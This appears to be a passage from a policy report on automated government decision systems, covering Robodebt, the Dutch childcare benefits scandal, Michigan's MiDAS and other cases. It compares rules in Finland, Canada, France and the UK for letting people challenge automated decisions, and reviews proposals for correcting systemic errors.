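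The first settlement, in 2021, came before the royal commission made thousands of internal documents public. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and the government agreed to pay more. The new money includes A$475 million for compensation, but A$35 million of that goes to the company that helped fund the litigation. People who repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss. People who never paid, or who really owed at least as much as they paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them.

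Anyone who wants more than a fixed payment must submit evidence for an individual assessment, and can receive up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. One objector to the settlement pointed out that many recipients have no medical records to submit because they were too poor to see a doctor at the time. The burden of proof is again on the recipients, who spent years having to disprove their debts. Beach accepted the requirements because the fund is limited and the fixed payments offer a simpler route.

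About 125,000 people registered for compensation, fewer than three in ten of those who had received an unlawful debt. Gordon Legal, the law firm administering the settlement, expects to finish the fixed payments by March 2027 and begin the individual ones in mid-2028, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services. Some people will therefore wait more than a decade for full redress, even though the government admitted years ago that it had no proper legal basis for the debts.

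### Harm to health, finances and trust

The financial harm is the easiest to trace. The department deducted money from people's current benefits, seized tax refunds, took money from bank accounts and hired debt collectors on commission. A woman who loses a tax refund of A$2,000 might fall behind on her rent and pay A$300 in late fees. If the government returns the A$2,000 three years later, it will record her as fully repaid, although she is still A$300 short.

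It is harder to say how many people became ill. Recipients told the royal commission about anxiety, trauma and the shame of being treated as cheats, and one former worker said they had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder after the job. This is strong evidence that the scheme hurt these people. But people with the worst experiences are more likely to come forward, so their accounts cannot show how common such harm was. The commission warned against assuming that the staff it heard from were typical.

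The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide. It knew of another death that appeared to result from a Robodebt letter, and was confident that there had been more. Services Australia could not provide a number, and the commission accepted that a reliable one would be hard to produce. Even a complete list of people who died after receiving a debt would not show how many deaths the debts caused, because many people claim benefits during an illness or some other crisis. Letters and evidence from relatives can sometimes establish the cause in an individual case. The settlement takes this approach, and compensates people close to someone who died if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

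A study of the whole scheme would have to compare people who received a letter with similar people who did not. Comparing them with the general population would be misleading, because averaging flagged people with irregular work, who may already have had more debt and worse health. The letters went out over four years, so the study could compare people contacted early with people the department had not yet contacted.

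The commission lists a loss of faith in government among the effects. This seems very likely, but Robodebt was in the news for years, which may also have reduced trust among people who never received a debt. Someone who once had to fight off a false debt may decide not to claim a benefit the next time she needs it, and this would not appear in any of the government's figures.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

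In Australia, most of the tribunal decisions on averaging went against the department, which ignored them. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court sided with officials against parents for years.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents paid part of the bill themselves. The authority's risk model used nationality to flag families, which discriminated against some of them and exposed them to more checks. A strict reading of the law, not the model, determined how much a family had to repay. Under that reading, a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share lost the allowance for the whole year.

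A family might have an allowance of €9,000 and a share of €1,000, of which the mother can prove that she paid €900. On the strict reading, she loses the whole €9,000 because €100 is missing. Officials made this worse by treating many parents as fraudsters on weak evidence and refusing them ordinary repayment plans. Replacing the authority's model with a lottery would have changed which families received these repayment demands, but not how harsh the demands were.

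The scandal affected tens of thousands of families. Parents went to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the strict reading until October 2019. It then ruled that the authority could take account of what parents had actually paid. The court later reviewed its own part in the affair and acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

Publishing more rulings would not have helped these parents, because the published law was against them. Pressure from the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament did more to help them, and the government resigned in January 2021. Compensation has cost the state far more than it could have recovered from the families.

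### Automated fraud findings in Michigan

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records and could issue a finding of fraud without an official examining the case. As with Robodebt, failing to respond counted against the claimant. Some people never saw the agency's questions because it had posted them to online accounts they no longer used.

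A fraud finding did more damage than an ordinary debt, because the agency could add a penalty of several times the alleged overpayment and take the money from wages and tax refunds. The state's own review later found that the great majority of the fully automated findings were wrong. Findings in which an official had played some part were wrong less often, but their error rate was still high. This supports having a person check fraud findings, but suggests that a check alone is not enough.

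The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants and their lawyers had challenged them. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled only in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. By then, some had waited most of a decade.

### Why England's exam grades lasted only days

In August 2020, after the government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set A-level grades. The model relied heavily on each school's past results and gave many students lower grades than their teachers had proposed. Students protested, and within days the government and the regulator withdrew the calculated grades and let students use their teachers' grades instead.

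One explanation is that people correct harm fastest when it is simultaneous, visible and shared. Students received their results on the same morning, could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and knew that thousands of others had the same complaint. Robodebt letters arrived privately over several years, and each seemed to concern one person's failure to report income. HMRC's child benefit exercise also fits fairly well. The suspensions came within about three months, many parents could easily see the mistake because they had not emigrated, and HMRC changed its checks before the exercise was over.

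But Robodebt was highly visible by January 2017, when thousands of people could read about debts like their own, and it continued for nearly three more years, so publicity and a large number of victims were clearly not enough to stop it. The cost of changing course probably mattered as well. England already had a second set of grades and could adopt it at little direct cost, whereas Australia would have had to give up savings already in its budget. Australian ministers had also spent years talking about welfare cheats, which made it easier to dismiss people who complained about a debt than students who had lost a university place.

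A fast reversal can also be inaccurate. Teachers' grades were more generous than earlier years' exam results, so the new grades were fairer to many students but not necessarily a better measure of what everyone had learned.

These cases are too few to separate the effect of visibility from the effects of cost and political sympathy. They also all became well known. A fault that affects 200 people a year, each of whom believes she is the only one, would never appear in such a comparison and may well last longer than any of these did.

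## Decision procedures that make challenge possible

Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that turning a rule into code can change the rule without the public consultation that American agencies normally hold before making a new one. Her examples include Colorado's benefits software, which once asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars. It also seems to have applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, which the law did not allow. A claimant may get a hearing about her own case, but the officer who hears it cannot see the altered rule and probably assumes that the computer applied the right one.

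### Citron's proposals for records and hearings

Citron wanted every automated system to keep an audit trail showing which rules it had applied and who had entered the facts. The agency would use the trail to write the letter explaining its decision. A letter to a cancer patient might then have stated that her savings exceeded a limit, and a lawyer could have seen that no such limit existed. Citron wanted audit trails to be compulsory because a contractor competing on price has a reason to leave them out.

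For hearings, she proposed training officers about automation bias and making them explain in detail which computer-generated facts or findings they had relied on. She cited research in which each measure reduced the bias. Later reviews are less encouraging about training, so the written reasons may be the more useful half. Even if writing them doesn't change the officer's mind, the next judge has something to examine. (An officer could still write "I find the tax record reliable" in every case. The duty would work better if the officer also had to answer the claimant's own point.)

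Citron's most original argument concerns *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the 1976 Supreme Court case that American courts follow when deciding how much procedure a person is due. A court weighs what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Suppose a claimant has lost $900 and an expert would charge $40,000 to find the fault in the software. A court looking only at that claim would refuse to pay for the expert. But if the same fault has taken $900 from each of 2,000 other people, the expert could save them $1.8 million, and Citron would let the court count that. However, nobody knows how many others are affected until somebody has looked, so the judge would have to guess from clues, such as whether every claim goes through the disputed step.

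She also wanted vendors to publish their source code, and agencies to test it on invented cases for which independent policy experts had worked out the right answers. Agencies would rerun the tests whenever the policy changed. She would not automate some policies at all, including any that let people plead extenuating circumstances.

### The 2024 recommendations, from purchase to appeal

Sixteen years later, *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) made 17 recommendations after a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. Citron had mostly described an agency's duties to claimants, whereas these recommendations cover the whole life of a system, starting before the agency decides to adopt one.

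At that stage the agency should tell the public what it is considering and be willing to drop the idea. If the system could harm people, its designers should choose a technique that those people and their representatives can understand. The agency should also consult the lawyers who handle appeals in the programme. This is good advice, since a welfare adviser might have told Denise Harker's department that employers sometimes report a final month's pay twice.

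Next, the contract should require the supplier to make contestability a core feature and bar it from using trade secrecy to frustrate a challenge. With such a contract, the Houston school district could have insisted on a way to correct one teacher's score without paying to rerun everybody's. The same requirements would apply to states that run federal programmes and to private companies whose scores the government uses.

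Before launch, the agency should test whether people can challenge the system's decisions, as well as whether the system is accurate. It could, for example, give volunteers letters that contain a planted error and count how many find it and get it corrected. Nobody whose real case is part of a pilot should end up worse off than under the old system.

Once the system is running, the agency should tell each person that software took part in her case and what she would have to show to contest the result. If she challenges the decision, the agency must also be able to reproduce it, getting the same output from the same inputs, so it must record which version of the software it used. Reproducing a decision is easy enough with fixed rules, but many language models give different answers to the same request, and a supplier may withdraw a model before the appeal is heard. The agency could save the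 summary that its official read, but that would not let it rerun the model to find out whether a corrected fact would have produced a different summary.

On appeal, the legal test takes priority over the software's version of it. If the law grants treatment that is a "medical necessity" and the program considers six factors, the patient may rely on a seventh. Judges who hear these appeals should have special training in the risks of automated systems.

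Finally, the agency should monitor the number and nature of challenges, and keep a way to abandon the system (an "off-ramp"). Landau and colleagues reasonably suggest that many challenges may point to a flaw. A low number of challenges would be poor evidence that the system works, because most people never appeal.

The recommendations give no costs or order of priority, so an agency that can afford only a few of them gets little help in choosing. They were also meant to become binding federal standards, building on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

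### Three sets of rules in operation

Finland, Canada and France already bind their officials to some of these ideas, though each has regulated a different part of the problem.

| | Finland | Canada | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Those that software makes without an official approving them | Those that software makes or assists, except plain calculations | Individual decisions based wholly or partly on an algorithm |
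| Who must comply | National and local authorities, and private bodies doing public administrative work | About 97 federal institutions | National and local authorities |
| What the person learns | That software decided, and where to find the published decision to use it | More as the likely impact rises | That an algorithm was used, with details on request |
| Where a human is required | On review | For the final decision, at the two highest impact levels | On an administrative appeal |

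#### Finland

Since May 2023, Finland's Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, *434/2003*, 2003) has let software decide a matter if it needs no case-by-case judgment or if an official has already made the judgments. The software must follow rules that people have drawn up in advance from the law. An authority may generally automate a decision about an individual only if that person can ask for a full review free of charge, and software may not decide the review. This condition doesn't apply when the software grants the person's request.

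Limiting automated decisions to fixed rules excludes most of what people now call AI. The Finnish Ministry of Justice's *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025) confirms that current law does not allow a more or less autonomous AI system to decide a case. But the government wants to permit AI decisions, and the ministry will be studying possible changes until the end of 2027.

There is some evidence that Finnish agencies are complying. The Patent and Registration Office, PRH, publishes a deployment decision for each automated procedure. One of them, *Päätös automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotosta* (2025), covers a fee for businesses that ignore a reminder to file information with the trade register. Traficom, the transport agency, uses no machine learning in its automated decisions and passes cases that need individual assessment to an official. These publications show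 that agencies disclose what they do, but not whether they now correct more errors.

The Act also leaves two large gaps. First, its special rules do not apply when PRH's software drafts a decision and an official then handles it, so they would not have covered Denise's caseworker. Second, special legislation can override the Act. For example, Finnish Customs has started to use automated decision-making in some requests for review under customs law, even though the general rule keeps software out of reviews.

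Restricting automated decisions to fixed rules also does not guarantee that the rules are good. Robodebt's income averaging was predictable but had no legal basis. Finnish law would have required one, as Australian law did, but somebody would still have had to notice that it was missing.

#### Canada

Canada's rules are stricter for systems that could do more harm. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before it puts a system into use. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system in one of four levels. At level I, the effects are probably minor and brief, and the department needs no peer review, staff training or special approval. At level IV, the effects may be irreversible, and the department must consult at least two qualified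 experts, train its staff repeatedly, have a human make the final decision and get approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

Scaling the duties to the impact is sensible, because software that renews fishing permits does not need review by two professors. But officials fill in the questionnaire themselves, including the part about how reversible the harm is. A department could rate a six-week suspension of benefit as brief and reversible, even though a tenant could lose her flat in the fifth week.

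The Directive covers advisory software, unlike the Finnish rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes data matching, fraud scores and summaries that officials read before deciding. It excludes calculations and simple criteria set by law. A department might describe income averaging as a calculation, but assuming that someone earned the same amount all year looks more like a judgment.

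The guide also notes that the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt from the Directive. That agency pays Canada's child benefit, so the Directive would not cover a Canadian version of HMRC's use of flight records.

For people who object, the Directive mainly requires departments to tell them how they can already challenge a decision. It creates no new appeal, and penalties for breaking it are handled between the department and the Treasury Board.

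The evidence of compliance is mixed. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments concerned a single department, immigration. Assessments improved when lawyers and subject experts joined the technical staff who used to write them alone. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes amendments in June 2025 that strengthened transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada.

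The government has also published an early version of a register of its AI systems. It compiled the register partly from old freedom-of-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, which suggests it had no complete list of its own. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) criticise the register for describing AI as a reliable tool rather than as a way of making decisions that people might dispute. They warn that it could offer "visibility without contestability".

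#### France

French law concentrates on explanation. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, a decision about an individual that relies on an algorithm must include a notice saying so. If the person asks, the authority must explain how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used and where they came from, which parameters and weights it applied to the person's case, and what operations it carried out. Exceptions for official secrets and the detection of offences could exempt many fraud models.

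A 2018 French law let authorities make more decisions by software alone, if they control the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it treated the person affected. The law bars fully automated decisions that use sensitive data and fully automated rulings on administrative appeals. That year the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, applied the requirement of control to machine learning, ruling that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control.

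This duty is stronger than a promise to publish existing information. The Arkansas officials who did not understand their home-care algorithm could have handed over every document they had and still failed the French test.

Since July 2020, fully automated decisions have been void if they lack the required notice. But a person whose decision letter does not mention an algorithm has little reason to suspect that one was used, so she is unlikely to discover that the decision is void.

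### The features of a single decision

None of the three countries requires everything that would have helped Denise. Some of the missing features are quite ordinary.

When a decision names an official, the claimant can call someone who can look at the file and change the result. Yurrita Semperena's interviews suggest that dealing with such people greatly affects whether someone can object. Finnish decisions normally have to name a contact, but the Act waives this for automated ones, presumably because no official handled the case, even though claimants need a name most in these cases. Some staff will reasonably worry about abuse, and a first name with a direct number would serve nearly as well as a full name.

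Departments should store a copy of the inputs and software version used on the day of each decision, so that a reviewer can reconstruct it later. Departments often correct data and update programs. If someone appeals in November against a decision made in March, a reviewer who runs the current software on the current data may get a different answer and not know why.

Cognitive forcing could also work in a review, with the reviewer recording her own view of the evidence before she sees the software's recommendation. If the two differ, she has to explain her choice between them. The review can't be fully blind, because people rarely challenge decisions in their favour, so the reviewer can guess what the software recommended. It also wouldn't be enough in Denise's case, because a reviewer who sees two wage reports and no risk score, but doesn't read the bank statements or contact the employer,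 may still conclude that Denise was paid twice.

Where authorities charge for a review, making it free removes the most visible deterrent. British benefit claimants already pay nothing for a review or an appeal, but they still have to spend time, gather evidence and cope with the worry. In Britain, offering reviews by telephone would therefore probably achieve more than promising not to charge.

Suspending recovery while a challenge is open gives the department a reason to review it quickly. If the department is already taking money from Denise each month, a slow review hurts her and benefits the department. Under Finnish law, an authority generally may not enforce a decision that is open to internal review until the decision is final, unless other legislation, the nature of the decision or the public interest requires immediate enforcement.

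### One debt notice under two procedures

Suppose that Denise's benefit falls by 55p for each pound she earns. The duplicate report of £1,240 therefore produces a debt of £682.

| | Poor procedure | Redesigned procedure |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | Demands £682 because "official records show undeclared earnings" | Proposes a debt of £682, lists both wage reports with dates and the employer's name, and shows the sum |
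| Contact | A general helpline | Ruth Bell, who can cancel the debt |
| Recovery | £60 a month from the next payment | None until the deadline passes or a review ends |
| If Denise doesn't reply | The debt stands | Bell checks the wage reports with the employer before confirming it |
| Review | An official opens the file at the words "overpayment confirmed" | A second official reads the evidence first and the recommendation last |

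Under the poor procedure, Denise has to guess which earnings the letter refers to. If she asks for a review, loses and appeals, she may wait about ten months for the tribunal. By then she will have repaid £600 of a debt she did not owe.

In the redesigned version, Denise sees the same amount from the same employer listed twice and calls Bell. Bell checks with the employer, cancels the debt and has the duplicate entry removed. This might take 40 minutes of staff time. If Bell refused, the second official would have Denise's bank statements and a copy of the original data, and Denise would keep her £60 a month in the meantime.

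The row about not replying may matter most. HMRC treated silence as a sign that parents had emigrated, and Robodebt treated it as a reason to average recipients' income. In the redesigned procedure, if someone doesn't reply, Bell draws no conclusion about their case and has to find out the facts herself.

### What the better procedure costs

All this takes staff and time, and some of the people who use it will owe the money. Suppose the department sends 10,000 debt notices a year for an average of £682. Of the 3,000 people who challenge theirs, 1,000 owe nothing. If each review takes 45 minutes and an hour of staff time costs £30, the reviews cost £67,500. The other 2,000 people owe £1.36 million between them. If the delay means that the department never collects 5% of that, it loses another £68,200. For about £136,000, it has cancelled £682,000 of false debts. (These figures are invented,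 and a department with few false debts would get a much worse bargain.)

The department's accounts might show the £682,000 as a loss too, particularly if it had promised the finance ministry savings. As with Robodebt, that isn't a real loss to the public, but an official with a savings target has a reason to treat it as one. That incentive may be a bigger obstacle to reform than the staff costs.

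Fraud is a stronger objection when the department would have to keep paying someone than when it would only have to wait for an old debt. A dishonest claimant who keeps receiving benefit costs more every week, and may challenge the decision just to delay it. A department could put a time limit on continued payments, and let an official stop them earlier if the official records specific evidence that the claim is false. A risk score alone should not count as such evidence, because the exception would then apply so widely that the rule would protect few claimants.

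Extra steps also slow decisions down, but the department needs them only when it intends to refuse, reduce or reclaim something. Software can approve a straightforward claim overnight without harming the claimant, and Finland's exemption for decisions that grant a request follows the same reasoning. CISAC's *Challenging the Machine*, a summary of the American recommendations, points out that individual challenges can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run, which may offset some of the cost of the extra steps.

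The most serious weakness of any review is that most people won't ask for it. A system that depends on reviews leaves the public to find its mistakes, as the title of the University of Helsinki's article *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* suggests. The article reports on research by a legal scholar and a sociologist who read the statements submitted while Finland was drafting its law. They had the impression that the legislation had been prepared on the administration's terms.

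In the invented department, 7,000 people do not challenge their notices. If one in ten of them owes nothing, 700 false debts worth £477,400 remain, however good the review is. A ten-minute check of every notice before it goes out, looking for signs of error such as identical payments from a job that has just ended, would cost £50,000. If the check caught only half of the 1,700 false debts, it would spare 850 people, including 350 who would never have challenged their notices. A department that can afford only one improvement should probably start with this check.

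## Correcting a whole system instead of one decision

The ten-minute check would catch some false debts, but the matching software would keep counting final wages twice. This double counting is a systemic error, meaning a fault in a rule, model or data source that makes many decisions wrong in the same way. To correct it, somebody has to see many cases at once and be able to change how the department handles all of them.

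### Why appeals miss the pattern

Suppose a fault makes 2,000 decisions wrong in a year and 7% of the people affected appeal, which is the overall appeal rate for Personal Independence Payment (PIP). Of these 140 appeals, the department concedes 60 before the hearing. The other 80 go to 50 tribunal judges, who also hear thousands of other cases. Each judge sees one or two appeals involving the fault, perhaps months apart, and has little reason to connect them. An analyst with all 140 cases in one spreadsheet might spot the fault in an afternoon.

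Only the department has all the files. It also chooses which appeals to concede, and a concession ends the dispute before a judge writes anything that another claimant could use. This need not be sinister. An official who sees that Denise Harker received her final wages once should concede promptly, but may then close the file without asking why the software counted them twice. (In Robodebt, the department kept quiet about its losses for years.)

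Some faults can't be seen in any single case. Until August 2020, the Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applications. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, said in Hansard's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2024) that it gave white people from favoured countries faster processing. An applicant whose case was handled more slowly would have noticed only a delay or a refusal. To show bias, somebody had to compare how different nationalities were treated. The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool after a migrants' rights charity and Foxglove, a digital-rights group, challenged it.

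Clement-Jones also cited research by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, which found that a DWP algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error. Thousands of households a month faced unnecessary investigations. Since nobody can appeal against an investigation, a mistake on this scale could fail to appear in the tribunal's figures.

### Watchdogs and group claims

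Several British institutions can look beyond one person's case, but none has every power that a systemic error calls for.

| | Can act without a complaint | Can demand internal documents | Can stop a system | Can get people money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary ombudsman | No | Yes | No | By recommending it |
| National Audit Office | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Data-protection regulator (ICO) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the system breaks data-protection law | No |
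| Equality regulator (EHRC) | Yes | Yes, in a formal inquiry or investigation | Through a court | Not directly |
| Group claim for damages | No, somebody has to sue | Yes, through the court | Indirectly | Yes |

An ombudsman can use a few complaints to expose a general practice. The Dutch national ombudsman did this in August 2017, when he reported on the treatment of 232 families in the childcare benefits affair and recommended compensation. The first payments came more than two years later, because an ombudsman's recommendations are usually not binding.

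Auditors can find errors that the people affected would never complain about. From 2011, DWP moved claimants from older sickness benefits to Employment and Support Allowance, and often failed to check whether they also qualified for a means-tested addition. In March 2018, the National Audit Office reported an estimate that DWP had underpaid about 70,000 people, by £5,000 on average. These people had received an award and regular payments, so few had reason to suspect an error. But auditors usually find errors after the wrong amounts have been paid, and they cannot order a department to pay anyone.

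The ICO comes closest to being able to shut down a whole system, because it can order a public body to stop processing personal data. Since 2022, it has generally preferred reprimands to fines for public bodies, partly because a fine takes money from the services they provide. In December 2021, the Dutch regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the state and none of it went to the parents.

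The Equality and Human Rights Commission can examine a policy without waiting for a victim, because equality law requires public bodies to consider how a policy will affect different groups. In November 2020, it found that the Home Office had not properly considered these effects when developing its "hostile environment" immigration measures. The Home Office signed an agreement to improve, but by then some of the measures had been in force for more than six years.

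A group claim lets people share the cost of lawyers and experts. After 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, the High Court ruled in December 2019 that earlier versions of Horizon had not been reliable, which helped people overturn their convictions. But most of the £57.75 million settlement went on legal and funding costs, leaving the claimants about £12 million, or roughly £21,600 each. Small losses are even harder to litigate. If 500 people each lost £682, as Denise did, their claim would be worth £341,000, probably less than the cost of a technical trial.

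### Reopening similar cases after a loss

A cheaper remedy would be a duty to reopen similar cases. When a department lost or conceded an appeal that exposed a fault common to other decisions, it would have to find and correct those decisions without waiting for anyone to ask.

British benefits law limits how far a ruling can correct past errors for other claimants. Under section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998, when a higher tribunal or court rules that DWP misread the law, other claimants can generally benefit only from the date of the ruling. Someone whom DWP had underpaid for the previous five years because of the same misreading would get nothing for those years. The rule protects the public finances from unexpected judgments, but it also gives a department a financial incentive to delay them.

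DWP at first used this rule to offer the 70,000 people on Employment and Support Allowance arrears only from October 2014, the date of a tribunal ruling. After the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, brought a legal challenge, DWP agreed in July 2018 to pay arrears from the date it had moved each person to the new benefit.

The courts have also hesitated to reopen cases wholesale. *TN (Vietnam)* concerned a 2005 fast-track procedure for asylum seekers appealing from detention, which was structurally unfair because it gave them too little time to prepare. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the appeal, as UKSC Blog (2021) reports. People who had lost under the procedure could not have those decisions set aside automatically, but had to show unfairness in their own cases.

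That makes some sense for asylum appeals, because one person may have had all her evidence ready while another had no chance to obtain any. It is a poor model for software that counts duplicate wage reports twice, because the program treats every such report the same way and the department can search its database for identical payments from the same employer.

The duty would need a few limits. The search may find people whom the department overpaid, so claimants should not risk a reduction because somebody else won an appeal. Old records may be missing, and a search can't find faults in how officials judged credibility. In those cases, the department could still write to the people likely to be affected and offer them a new decision.

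### *R (A)* and the risk of unfair decisions

In July 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the use of judicial review to challenge a faulty system in *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. A, a convicted child sex offender, challenged Home Office guidance on when the police may tell members of the public about an offender's record. After he won an earlier case in 2012, the Home Office had added a reminder that the police should consider hearing from the offender first. A argued that the guidance still did not explain when the law required this, but all five judges ruled against him.

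Before this case, lower courts had sometimes struck down a policy because it created an "unacceptable risk" of unlawful decisions, as Daly explains in *Firming Up Judicial Review of Soft Law*. The Supreme Court replaced that test with a narrower one from the 1980s case *Gillick*. Under that test, a policy is unlawful if it sanctions, positively approves or encourages unlawful conduct. This can happen when guidance misstates the law, when a body with a duty to give accurate legal advice fails to do so, or when guidance is presented as a full account of the law but is misleading.

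The judges had practical reasons. Public bodies often have no duty to issue guidance, and officials might stop writing it if courts demanded the detail of a legal textbook. Judges would also have to decide hypothetical cases. Nobody had explained what makes a risk unacceptable, and courts are not well equipped for the statistical analysis that finding out might require.

The manual in Denise's department might tell staff to suspend payments on any match and ignore the claimant's evidence. If the law requires staff to consider that evidence, the manual directs them to break the law, and a court can strike it down. A different manual might tell staff to consider all the evidence but give them ten minutes a case, and three in ten suspensions might turn out to be wrong. That manual would probably survive a challenge under *R (A)*, because an official could in theory follow it lawfully. Claimants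 would then have to challenge their suspensions one by one.

Daly doubts that the new test removes numbers from the argument. The court must still decide whether a policy will lead to unlawful treatment in "a material and identifiable number of cases", which involves predicting how officials will use it. He also points out that courts may still consider statistical evidence when deciding whether a rule obstructs access to justice. Judges can evidently work with statistics when the legal question requires it.

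Oddly, the test could also make a department safer from challenge if it uses a system that nobody can read. With fixed rules, anyone who reads the code can see that every claimant with a duplicate wage report will get the wrong answer, so a court might accept that the wrongly treated cases are identifiable from the outset. A machine-learning model's errors may show up only in its results, which is the kind of evidence that troubled the judges. A claimant might avoid this problem by relying on equality law, as Ed Bridges did in the facial recognition case.

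### Lord Sales's algorithm commission

In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021), Lord Sales, who wrote the *R (A)* judgment with Lord Burnett, proposes an expert commission to do the technical work. It would be staffed by people who understand code, assisted by lawyers and ethicists, and would examine important systems before and after they went into use. Suppliers would have to trust it with commercially sensitive code, which it would keep confidential, but it would hear from the public and publish as much of its findings as possible.

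Courts could refer a question about code to the commission instead of hearing two rival experts. In a challenge to Denise's department, a judge could ask the commission whether the program counts duplicate reports twice and how many claims this has affected. The commission could refer human-rights questions to the courts. Sales suggests the commission might also act as a regulator, like those for utilities, or even as a kind of constitutional court for software.

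He admits that it would not be cheap, that finding all the important algorithms would be difficult, and that one expert elite would be monitoring another. He thinks open procedures could reduce this last danger, and that the influence of algorithms on people's lives justifies the cost.

A commission that examined only code would miss some of the worst faults. In the child benefit exercise, the main mistakes were in how HMRC used the flight matches, not necessarily in the software. The commission would need to examine the whole procedure, including what officials do with a match and how long they have to do it. It would also need somebody who had worked in a benefits office, as well as programmers and ethicists.

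The article also suggests that courts, perhaps with the commission's help, could identify cases that raise the same systemic issue and decide them together through a pilot case or group litigation. This would not require a new institution, but someone would have to read the incoming claims to identify those that share an issue.

### The Open Rights Group's proposals

In his paper for Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott is less confident in courts. He argues that their limited role prevents them from addressing systemic problems, and that telling someone AI was involved in her case does little if she can't act on the information. Four of his eight proposals would apply to a system throughout its life.

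Before using a system, a public body would have to assess whether it complied with data-protection law, equality law and the human rights relevant to its purpose. While it was in use, auditors would periodically test whether it was lawful and met other standards set in advance, and courts could use the results as evidence. The body would have to report errors, particularly harmful ones, to a public register. If the system posed a high risk to human rights, its approval would expire after a fixed period and the body would have to reapply.

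He adds that approval should cover only a specified use. This might have helped with child benefit, where HMRC did not follow the procedure it had tested in its pilot. A new approval would have given somebody a reason to compare the two procedures.

A sunset clause ends a system after a set period unless it is renewed, so a bad system doesn't continue by default. With a two-year limit, Robodebt would have needed a new approval in mid-2017, after Terry Carney's tribunal ruling and months of bad publicity. But if the department that ran the scheme had also supplied the evidence for its renewal, it could have cited the Ombudsman's favourable report from that April. Someone outside the department, with access to the tribunal's decisions, would therefore have to decide on renewal.

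Expiry also suits some systems better than others. If the approval for a fraud score lapses, staff can choose cases at random until someone renews it. But millions of people still need their pensions when the approval for the software that pays them lapses, so the expiry clause for a payment system should stop new deductions and penalties while keeping payments going.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott would give these powers to an independent authority, answerable to Parliament, that could prevent a public body from deploying a system. Unlike the most modest version of Sales's commission, this authority would not have to wait for a judge or minister to act on its advice.

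### Where reform stands

#### The United Kingdom

Clement-Jones introduced a bill on public-authority algorithms in September 2024, drawing on Canada's directive. According to Hansard, it would have required public bodies to complete an impact assessment and a transparency record before deploying a system, and then to monitor it, train staff and give meaningful information to the people affected. It also provided for an independent dispute resolution service, according to Wiggin's *AI in the Public Sector*.

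The House of Lords passed the bill on 7 February 2025. The government had reservations, arguing that the existing transparency register and data-protection law already did much of what the bill set out to do. UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* lists the bill under the 2024–26 session, which has ended. A private member's bill falls if it has not passed both Houses by the end of its session.

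Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights began an inquiry into AI in July 2025, took more than 70 written submissions and published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. According to its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee wants an AI bill, prior approval for some high-risk systems and a single statutory regulator that could impose sanctions and would be the central point of contact for people with concerns about AI. The committee thinks that having a human present is not enough to make a decision meaningfully human.

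Rijo (2026) counts 20 recommendations in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. The government was due to respond by 14 November but had not done so by 1 December, when Open Rights Group published *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). In the letter, campaigners and academics urged the prime minister to act. Earlier, in January, the minister for AI had declined to say whether a bill was coming (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

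An AI regulator might have no power over some of the systems that have done the most harm. Horizon was accounting software, and Robodebt estimated fortnightly income by dividing a year's pay by 26. Clement-Jones's bill covered algorithmic systems generally. The Conservatives objected that this was too broad and preferred a definition limited to autonomous and adaptive systems, which would have excluded Robodebt. It would be safer to define the systems covered by how their decisions can affect people than by the technology they use.

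#### Australia

The Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with clear routes of review and business rules that independent experts could examine. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. In November 2023, the government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and a year later it published a consultation paper on the framework. When the consultation closed in January 2025, the main design choices were still open, including which decisions the framework should cover.

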